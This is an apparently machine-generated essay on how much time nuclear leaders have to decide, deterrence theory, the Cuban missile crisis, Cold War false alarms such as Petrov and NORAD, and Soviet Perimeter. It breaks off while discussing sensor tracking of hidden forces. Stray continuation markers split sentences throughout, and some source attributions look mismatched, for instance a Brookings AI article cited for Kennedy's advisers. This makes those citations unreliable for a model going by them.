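Bombers gave leaders time to decide because radar could detect them long before they arrived and because they could turn back. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that American planners expected the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic, to leave "adequate time" for decisions. Under the US Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, crews took off on an alarm and returned unless they received an order to continue, so a president could react to a doubtful warning without starting a war.

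Missiles took away both advantages. The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in 1957. Such a missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and nobody can call it back. The first American missile-detection radars gave only about 15 minutes' warning. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast can land within 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

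In 1961 a senator asked McNamara, the defence secretary, whether 15 minutes was enough. McNamara replied that it was enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference, send an order and launch every bomber on alert and some of the missiles. He did not say how well a president could judge a warning that quickly.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes, minute by minute, how the United States would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons during a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for the American Minuteman ICBM. His account includes satellites that did not exist in 1963, so leaders then would have had less warning.

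| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missiles' engines |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | Officials reach the president and call in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity with a code |
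| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon writes and sends the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads land |

The president has about seven minutes to decide. The first warheads may land at minute 27, and the ICBMs need five minutes to get away, so firing must begin by minute 22. Crews need two minutes before that and the Pentagon another two, which moves the deadline to minute 18. Stating and authenticating the choice takes about another minute, so the decision must come by about minute 17. Detection, assessment, finding the president and the briefing take up the first ten minutes. Briefers will interrupt the remaining seven with updates.

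Other estimates differ because they are based on different times for each step. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, repeats a figure of at most 12 minutes for the president's decision, while Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three. The president may have no time if the missile comes from a nearby submarine. In Blair's estimate, the other steps take about 20 minutes, so a warhead that arrives in 15 would land before the American ICBMs had left, even if the president decided instantly.

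There is little room for advice either. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, takes part in the conference and helps to authenticate the order. The Congressional Research Service (2021) explains that he is in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, both in exercises and in real events.

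### Why retaliation was hard to guarantee

The seven minutes matter most to a government that will lose its weapons if it waits. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a country deters an attack only with the weapons it would have left afterwards. He disagreed with most commentators of the late 1950s, who did not worry about losing weapons in a first strike because they assumed that two nuclear arsenals would automatically cancel each other out. *Foreign Affairs* published a version of the paper in January 1959, and it became one of the best-known essays of the nuclear age.

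Wohlstetter disputed a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack, even if all ten were in strong shelters at separate sites.

Surviving an attack is only one of six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The force must first be affordable and safe to run in peacetime. It must then survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered. If 80 per cent of the weapons that reach each of the last five hurdles get past it, only about 33 per cent get past all five. An enemy who studies the force will also attack it where it is weakest.

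Buying more bombers and spreading them over more bases did not solve the problem. Wohlstetter put the five-year cost of a squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, at about half a billion dollars. The Soviet missile that could destroy an unprotected squadron might cost $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one.

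He also noticed that faster weapons could slow decisions. Nobody can recall a missile, so a president needs much stronger evidence to fire one than to send bombers. The decision to fire will therefore take longer and may never come.

Wohlstetter was right that retaliation needs planning, but he probably exaggerated how easily deterrence could fail. He expected that the Soviet Union could attack with almost no warning in the early 1960s. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. Its force was much smaller and more exposed than the American one, yet it seems to have deterred Washington. Near the end of his presidency, Kennedy heard that the Soviet reply to an American first strike would kill 30 million Americans, and he concluded that such a strike was "not possible for us". But he was at a briefing in calm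 conditions, and a leader who thinks that an attack is coming anyway faces a different choice.

### The fear of being second

The economist Thomas Schelling studied that choice in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two rational governments could be trapped by their expectations of each other. Each has some small reason to fear an attack. Each also knows that the other's fear might lead it to attack, which is another reason to strike first.

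A simple calculation, not Schelling's own, shows why the advantage of going first matters so much. Suppose a country would lose 20 million people in a war it started and 100 million in a war its enemy started. If its leaders want only to minimize expected losses, they will attack once they think the chance of an enemy attack is above 20 per cent. At 15 per cent they wait. Then an alarm sends their bombers into the air. They realize that the enemy can see the bombers and may be frightened too, so they raise their estimate to 25 per cent and attack.

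Now suppose the enemy's weapons would survive a first strike, and a war that the country started would kill 95 million of its people. Its leaders would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the enemy would attack before striking first made sense, and few alarms could make them that sure.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, applied this reasoning to false alarms. An accident can start a war only if somebody decides to act on it, so one remedy is to remove the reason for deciding in a hurry. He gave the example of keeping armed bombers in the air. This might cause more crashes than keeping them on the ground, but it could still make accidental war less likely, because a government with some bombers safely aloft has time to check an alarm. If the enemy knows that the other side can wait, it has less reason to fear a panicked attack and can wait too.

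A country could also deter an attack by being ready to launch on warning. Schelling thought every alarm would then force an awful choice between starting a war by mistake and losing the means to retaliate. Better sensors would help but could not remove the choice. In his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given amount of money, making one error rarer generally makes the other more common.

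Schelling's argument challenged both supporters of more weapons and supporters of fewer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a response to Wohlstetter, concluded that deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming", but Schelling warned that a force able to destroy the enemy's weapons also makes the enemy more afraid to wait. By the same reasoning, a disarmament treaty that left each side with a few vulnerable missiles could make both sides more afraid to wait.

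### What silos and submarines changed

The first American ICBMs were easy targets. They stood at or near the surface and used liquid oxygen, which crews could not leave in the tanks for long. In October 1962 the Air Force began to deploy Minuteman, which used solid fuel and sat in underground concrete silos built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. The silos were miles apart, so one warhead could not destroy two of them.

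McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. If an incoming warhead has a 30 per cent chance of destroying its target silo, an attacker that fires seven at each silo uses 7,000 warheads and still leaves about 80 silos intact (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). The Soviet Union had far fewer than 7,000 long-range missiles. With one warhead on each missile, an attacker would use up its own force faster than it destroyed the other side's, so striking first would leave it worse off.

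Submarines more completely removed the need to hurry. The first one armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Waiting an hour or a week to fire does not make a hidden submarine easier to find, so a president with submarines at sea could respond to an alarm by waiting to see whether anything exploded.

Getting the order through, the third of Wohlstetter's hurdles, was the weak point. He warned that an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres. The United States built command posts underground and put another in an aircraft so that someone could still send the order after an attack on Washington, but those links were never as secure as the submarines.

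McNamara apparently saw survivable forces as an alternative to quick reactions. When an Air Force general argued that new warning satellites would make launch on warning possible, McNamara was "furious", according to a witness. He said the United States would never do so while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived. In August 1962 he rejected the satellites, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important.

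### Cuba, October 1962

Two months later, on 14 October, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on the 16th and kept the discovery secret for six days while he and his advisers argued over how to respond. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, many of which were not yet ready to fire. Early discovery and secrecy therefore did at least as much as silos and submarines to give Kennedy time to decide.

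Nearly all of Kennedy's advisers recommended non-nuclear air strikes on the missile sites, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, and on the first day he leaned the same way. The idea lost much of its appeal over the following days. The general who would have led the raid could not promise to destroy every missile. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. When the president told the country about the missiles on 22 October, he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and kept air strikes in reserve.

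An air strike would have been more dangerous than the advisers realized. They did not know how many nuclear weapons were already in Cuba, some of them short-range weapons for use against an invasion. Brookings suggests that Soviet troops might have responded by attacking the American base at Guantánamo Bay, or that submarine commanders might have fired nuclear torpedoes at American ships. If Kennedy had been forced to decide on 16 October, he would probably have ordered the bombing. The crisis is therefore the best evidence from these years that extra time can change a decision for the better.

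But time alone was not enough. The Joint Chiefs had the same six days and still wanted to attack, and a different president might have used the time to plan a better air strike. Brookings gives much of the credit to Kennedy's caution, which it traces to his combat experience in the Second World War and to the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

Once the crisis was public, the two governments communicated slowly. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The letter took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled that his embassy sent its coded cables through Western Union, which collected them by bicycle.

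The slow exchange gave both leaders time to consult and kept them from answering in the heat of a conversation. When Khrushchev publicly added a demand on 27 October that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter and privately promised to remove the Jupiters. Giving them up was a small military loss. Wohlstetter had questioned in 1958 whether missiles based so close to the Soviet Union could survive long enough to retaliate.

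But military events were moving faster than the letters. Also on 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval, and the submarine B-59, which had lost contact with Moscow, came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. The secretary of the Air Force had also wrongly told Kennedy that the first Minutemen would take hours to launch because of special safety precautions, when crews could have launched them immediately. On 28 October, Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Radio Moscow because the usual channels were too slow.

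In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and it opened at the end of August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages arrived quickly but still gave each side time to translate them and think about a reply.

Schelling had argued for something similar three years earlier. He wanted each government to be able to tell the other quickly that an explosion or a stray missile was an accident, and to ask it not to react. He also foresaw that if both sides had put their forces on high alert, neither would want to stand down first at the end of a crisis, so they would need a way to agree to do so together.

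A hotline is less useful once missiles seem to be in the air, because a government that had launched a surprise attack would have every reason to call it an accident. The other government can safely take time to check that claim only if its own weapons would survive the attack should the claim prove false.

### Launch on warning

The strongest objection to this account is that both superpowers later gave up much of the time to decide that silos and submarines had given them. By the 1970s Soviet missiles were becoming more accurate and could carry several warheads each, so one missile could now threaten several silos. Minuteman's solid fuel made it easy both to keep ready and to fire immediately, and the Air Force had told Kennedy that it could launch 20 of the missiles within 30 seconds. Launching on warning, before Soviet warheads arrived, was an obvious way to avoid losing the missiles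 in their silos.

In the early 1970s, satellites entered service that could detect a launch almost immediately, giving nearly 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. By 1979 the main American war plan included launch on warning as an option. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, believed the option would help deter an attack because the Soviet Union would have to consider that its missiles might hit empty silos.

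William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, wanted to remove the option of launching on warning. He wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to show that an attack on the ICBMs was under way, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. An earlier White House paper had found that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. Blair argued that the Soviet Union also came to depend on launch on warning as its sensors improved, though few documents about Soviet plans are available.

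But a plan for firing quickly does not oblige anyone to use it. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study requested by Congress, that the time pressure falls mainly on ICBMs in silos. Bombers can move if there is enough warning, and submarines on patrol are very hard to destroy. The seven minutes in Blair's timeline are therefore a deadline for launching the ICBMs before they are hit, and a president who lets it pass can still retaliate. American policy has long been not to rely on launch on warning, although a directive from President Ronald Reagan also called for keeping Soviet planners uncertain about it.

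This answers the objection about the weapons, but it is less reassuring about command. Chambers and colleagues accept that a president who expected to be killed, or to lose contact with the forces, might feel pressure to order a launch at once. They recommend protecting communications and preparing advisers better, while keeping the ability to launch quickly. The procedure may also push a president to act, because someone who has just been woken and given strike options with a deadline may not think of waiting as a choice.

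Brown and Lewis want the president to order the military to prepare and rehearse for retaliation that comes days after an attack, once it is clear what happened and who was responsible. They are more cautious about physical steps that slow a launch, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. In a crisis, each side might rush to put the warheads back, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. George W. Bush criticized the high alert as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither ended the quick-launch posture as president.

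## The people and procedures that stopped false alarms, 1962 to 1995

When forces can launch within minutes, much depends on who checks a warning and who can refuse an order. Several times between 1962 and 1995, American, Soviet or Russian forces reacted to an attack that was not happening, and each time the reaction ended before anyone fired a nuclear weapon. These incidents are the main evidence that human checks and refusals helped make deterrence governable. People who think the world survived the Cold War by luck cite them too.

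### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Specialists call this the always/never problem, because a lock that prevents an unauthorized explosion can also fail when a valid order arrives. Around 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first.

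Engineers have had the most success in preventing accidental detonations. The department requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a crash, fire or similar accident. Modern warheads contain two switches, called stronglinks, that keep electricity away from the detonators. One lets current through only after a person enters a particular pattern of signals, and the other only after sensors detect the motion of a real flight. Other parts, called weaklinks, are essential to the explosion but fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can damage the switches. Earlier weapons had less protection. When a B-52 bomber crashed in North Carolina in 1961, the accident defeated all but one of the safety devices on one of its two bombs.

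Those probabilities do not cover the chance that somebody fires a working weapon without permission or by mistake. One safeguard is the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to have access to a nuclear weapon alone. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The department investigates their backgrounds and health before assigning them, and re-evaluates them periodically.

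Another safeguard is the permissive action link, an electronic lock on the weapon itself. It came about partly because inspectors at NATO bases in Europe found a German pilot sitting in a plane loaded with American nuclear weapons, with one 18-year-old American sentry standing guard. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot for trying to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

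The first locks had three-digit combinations. Later ones took codes of up to 12 digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The armed forces adopted them slowly, and in 1974 the defence secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had none. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, said the unlock code for his missiles had been eight zeros, which the Air Force denies.

A launch also needs the cooperation of several people along the chain of command. Officers check the codes on a launch order at each stage, and in a Minuteman launch centre two of them must turn their keys together. A second launch centre normally has to do the same. But the officers check only whether the order is genuine, not whether it is wise, and the president needs nobody's agreement to give it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minutemen, asked how he could know that an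 order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

Military planners have a reason to dislike such questions. Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines an American instruction from 2020 that measures reliability as the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. On that measure, an officer who refuses a valid order counts as a failure of the system, even if the warning behind the order was false.

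### Volk Field and the submarine B-59

In two incidents during the Cuban missile crisis, one person or a few people could have fired nuclear weapons without a code from the capital. One began around midnight on 25 October 1962, when a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead of the sabotage alarm. Pilots there started the engines of fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles, which the Air Force meant to use against formations of Soviet bombers. A commander telephoned Duluth, learned of the mistake and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the fighters.

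Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) bases this account mainly on Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who found the incident in declassified documents. One of the pilots also remembered waiting on the tarmac and almost expecting to see incoming missiles. The basic story therefore has reasonable support, but its importance is easy to exaggerate. Sagan says all-out nuclear war would have taken many more steps. The pilots would have found no Soviet bombers, and the worst likely outcome was one of them mistaking an American bomber for an enemy.

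The danger was greater two days later on B-59, one of four Soviet submarines near Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The crews had endured extreme heat and breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012). On the night of 27 October, B-59 surfaced among American ships and aircraft because its batteries were exhausted. Planes flew low overhead, shone searchlights and fired cannon past the submarine, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently thought war had begun.

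The most detailed account comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. He said in 2012 that Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower with him and saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

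The National Security Archive (2022) notes that neither Ketov nor the three crew members who support his account witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he did not mention a nuclear torpedo or his own part in events. He said only that a captain blinded by the lights could have dived and then treated the encounter as war. He was angry with the journalist who had published the story, so he had a motive to play it down. The commanders' report of December 1962 left the incident out. It is fairly clear that Savitsky panicked and somebody stopped him, but much less clear how close he came to firing.

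### False missiles on American screens

The best-documented false alarms took place at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), whose headquarters in Colorado collected data from satellites and radars. It sent warnings to other command posts, including the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Staff at those posts could also see data from some of the sensors directly.

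A possible attack led to a telephone conference at one of three levels. Duty officers held the lowest-level conference at least 1,500 times a year. The second level, a threat assessment conference, brought in senior officers. The highest, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but none had ever been held. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980.

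Two of the five alarms began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. William Odom, the White House officer who later opposed launch on warning, took the warning call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the Soviet Union test-fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands. Odom reported the next day, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), that the possible landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

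On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test appeared on NORAD's live display and showed a mass attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays the explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, gave President Jimmy Carter. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the display made no sense. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed nothing. The conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes.

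Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Four months of tests did not reproduce the failure, and NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Accounts also disagree about the military reaction. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but he was writing secretly to a president who could check his claim.

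NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, so that they could tell the line was working. In June 1980, a computer chip costing less than 50 cents failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) uses declassified papers to reconstruct what followed.

At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty officer ordered bomber crews to go to their planes and start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2:28, and the crews soon shut the engines down. But at 2:31 the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2:37 a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. By about 2:40 staff at every command post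 believed the numbers were false. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a threat assessment conference at 2:49, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off two minutes later. The alert ended at 2:58.

Three days later, the false missiles appeared again after engineers restored the same computer setup to look for the fault. Everyone knew the system had been producing errors, but Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their planes and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

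Brown told Carter that other malfunctions were possible, but that the people reading the data left "no chance" of anything irreversible. Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Operators gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers although the sensors showed no attack, and their checklists had no option for distrusting the screen. He asks what they would have done with an assessment from a sophisticated AI system that NORAD itself could not explain. Brown was right that nobody came close to launching missiles in 1980, but the episode is better evidence that separate sources of information can limit the effects of an error than that people are good at recognizing one.

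A famous story about these alarms seems to have the wrong date. Robert Gates, later the CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates these calls to 9 November 1979.

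But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits June much better, and so do the missile counts, since the screens that night showed 200 missiles and then 2,020. If Gates reported the conversation accurately, a senior official was ready to recommend nuclear retaliation based on two telephone calls.

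### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported an American missile launch and then four more. It was a tense time. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) points out that NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of the warning bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

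Whether Petrov prevented a war is disputed. Podvig thinks he made a brave and correct decision but was not the last barrier. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. On a warning, he says, its leaders would at most have sent a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

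Blair believed that leaders who were told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to respond would have decided to retaliate. Podvig's account deserves more weight because it is more specific about how the system worked. But it describes what Soviet leaders planned to do, and frightened leaders do not always follow plans. Petrov did not know what they would do either. The system's designers were proud that computers, rather than people, judged whether an attack was under way, which made it harder for him to contradict the result.

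On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but its path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile could have begun a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might blind Russia's radars. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, and within minutes it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to the military command, for the first time.

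Some Western accounts call the 1995 alert the closest any nuclear power has come to launching by mistake. Several Russian specialists think it was fairly routine and suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it to look strong during his unpopular war in Chechnya. Relations with the United States were good at the time, which made a surprise attack hard to believe, but Soviet leaders might have responded differently to the same report during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

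### Perimeter

Soviet planners also worried about the opposite failure, in which a real attack killed the leaders before they could order retaliation. To guard against this, they built Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. If contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding on Soviet soil, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles in their silos.

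Accounts differ over whether the officers were needed. In interviews after the Cold War, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces said that sensors could trigger the system by themselves if they detected light, radiation and blast. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter, insisted that people made the final decision. The journalist David Hoffman, who drew on Yarynich for his book *The Dead Hand*, concluded that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The evidence best supports Hoffman's conclusion, but only Russian records could settle the matter. Even the version with officers worried Blair, because it gave so few people the power to launch and surrounded them with so much automation.

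Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Submarines gave an American president much the same benefit. However, the officers in Perimeter's bunker would have had almost no way to check the sensor readings. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American attack on the leadership. Whether to automate retaliation is being debated again, and the Soviet case offers little evidence either way because nobody has ever used the system in war.

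### When people were the danger

People caused many of these alarms as well as stopping them. Someone wired the klaxon at Volk Field incorrectly, and someone in Russia failed to pass on Norway's notice. On the submarine B-59, the danger came from the captain, and another officer restrained him.

Governments sometimes deliberately removed human checks on the use of nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave certain senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. A commander who wrongly believed Washington had been destroyed could then have started a nuclear war. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the risk of unauthorized launch would be greater after a first limited nuclear strike, when commanders need flexibility and political leaders most need tight control.

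People can also misread each other without any equipment failing. In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence officers already had orders to look for signs of a surprise attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported that Moscow feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. In 1990 a secret review for the US president concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without realizing it.

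The historian Simon Miles disputes this, arguing from Soviet and Eastern European sources that Moscow followed the exercise closely but did not expect an attack, and that the war scare is largely a myth. The aircraft alert is well established, but it does not show what the leaders believed. The 1990 review also found that American officers had kept the danger down by not raising their own alert in response. They did so on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets might be, so if the scare was real, their sensible choice was also partly luck.

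### What survival proves

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Such systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. NORAD's constant message fits this argument well, because it was meant to show that the line worked, yet it carried the false attack to the command posts.

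Sagan tested the idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). A rival theory held that organizations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Nuclear forces should have fit that theory well, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Sagan found many more close calls than he had expected. He also found that the organizations learned poorly, because officials tended to blame a cheap chip or a single careless person instead of the system's design. He thought the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

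NORAD did learn from some of its false alarms. After 1979 it built a separate test centre for $16 million, so that engineers no longer ran tests on the live warning system. After 1980 it replaced the message that was prone to causing false alarms with an ordinary test message, and gave staff a display of what they were sending out. But these measures mostly prevented repeats of the same accidents. In 1985 the GAO told Congress that the earlier false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

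The political scientist Kenneth Waltz was less worried than Sagan, whom he debated in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz argued that fear makes nuclear states careful. Leaders may hope to win a conventional war with few losses, but they can all see how destructive a nuclear war would be. He thought they therefore did not need perfect organizations, because even after a false alarm or an accidental explosion, someone still has to decide to go to war and will look hard for reasons not to. He could point out that none of the many mistakes Sagan had found led to nuclear war.

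Waltz's argument works well for Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 but less well for Savitsky, who seems to have turned to the torpedo because he was afraid. Fear encourages caution in someone who believes war can still be avoided, but it may discourage caution in someone who thinks war has already started. Waltz also assumes that a leader makes the decision, which is less certain when authority is delegated.

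Benoît Pelopidas, a scholar of nuclear history at Sciences Po in Paris, argues that researchers and officials give too little weight to luck. He calls a good outcome lucky when deliberate control cannot explain it, for example because disobedience, a breakdown or something outside anyone's control prevented the disaster. B-59 is a good example if Ketov's account is right, because Arkhipov happened to be on that submarine and not one of the other three, and a signals officer happened to be in the way. The November 1979 false alarm is a poor example, because the separate sensors worked as designed. Pelopidas worries that people who know how a crisis ended will assume somebody had it under control.

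The absence of nuclear war is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2 per cent a year throughout the roughly 45 years of the Cold War, the chance of avoiding one would still have been about 40 per cent (0.98^45).

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of none in 45 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 40 per cent |
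| 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 per cent |

The absence of nuclear war is evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, because the world would have needed extraordinary luck to avoid one if the risk had been 10 per cent a year. But it is weak evidence for telling a fairly safe system from a dangerous one. Someone who began by thinking that annual risks of 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent were equally likely should, after 45 years without nuclear war, still give the higher figure a chance of about 30 per cent. The real risk also varied from year to year, and it was surely much greater in October 1962 than in 1995.

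We can learn more from the near misses than from the final result if we ask why each one stopped. Suppose a false alarm must get past three checks, each of which catches nine errors in ten. One alarm in 1,000 gets through if the checks are independent, but nearly one in ten could get through if all three rely on the same faulty data. In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the computer's message with data from separate satellites and radars. Petrov had far less to compare his screen with, because the ground radars could not have detected real missiles until several minutes later.

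## Whether sensors and AI can find hidden nuclear forces, from 1991

A government can take its time over a doubtful warning only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack, and the weapons most likely to survive are those an enemy cannot find. Britain keeps all its nuclear missiles on submarines. Russia and China also keep some on large trucks, which can leave their bases in a crisis and hide in forests or tunnels. Cold War treaties let each superpower count the other's missile submarines without learning where they were on patrol.

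Sensors have improved enormously since 1991, and AI can search their data much faster than people can. The evidence suggests that hidden forces were never as safe as most strategists thought, but that finding all of them at the same time will remain extremely difficult.

### What American intelligence could find

Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, describe how the United States invested heavily in tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, with more success than most experts believed. They dispute strategists' long-held assumption that a country could easily build a force able to survive a first strike because nobody could keep track of such weapons. The United States listened for submarines with the Sound Surveillance System, a network of seabed microphones, and later with long strings of microphones towed behind ships. The Navy and the National Security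 Agency also intercepted radio signals.

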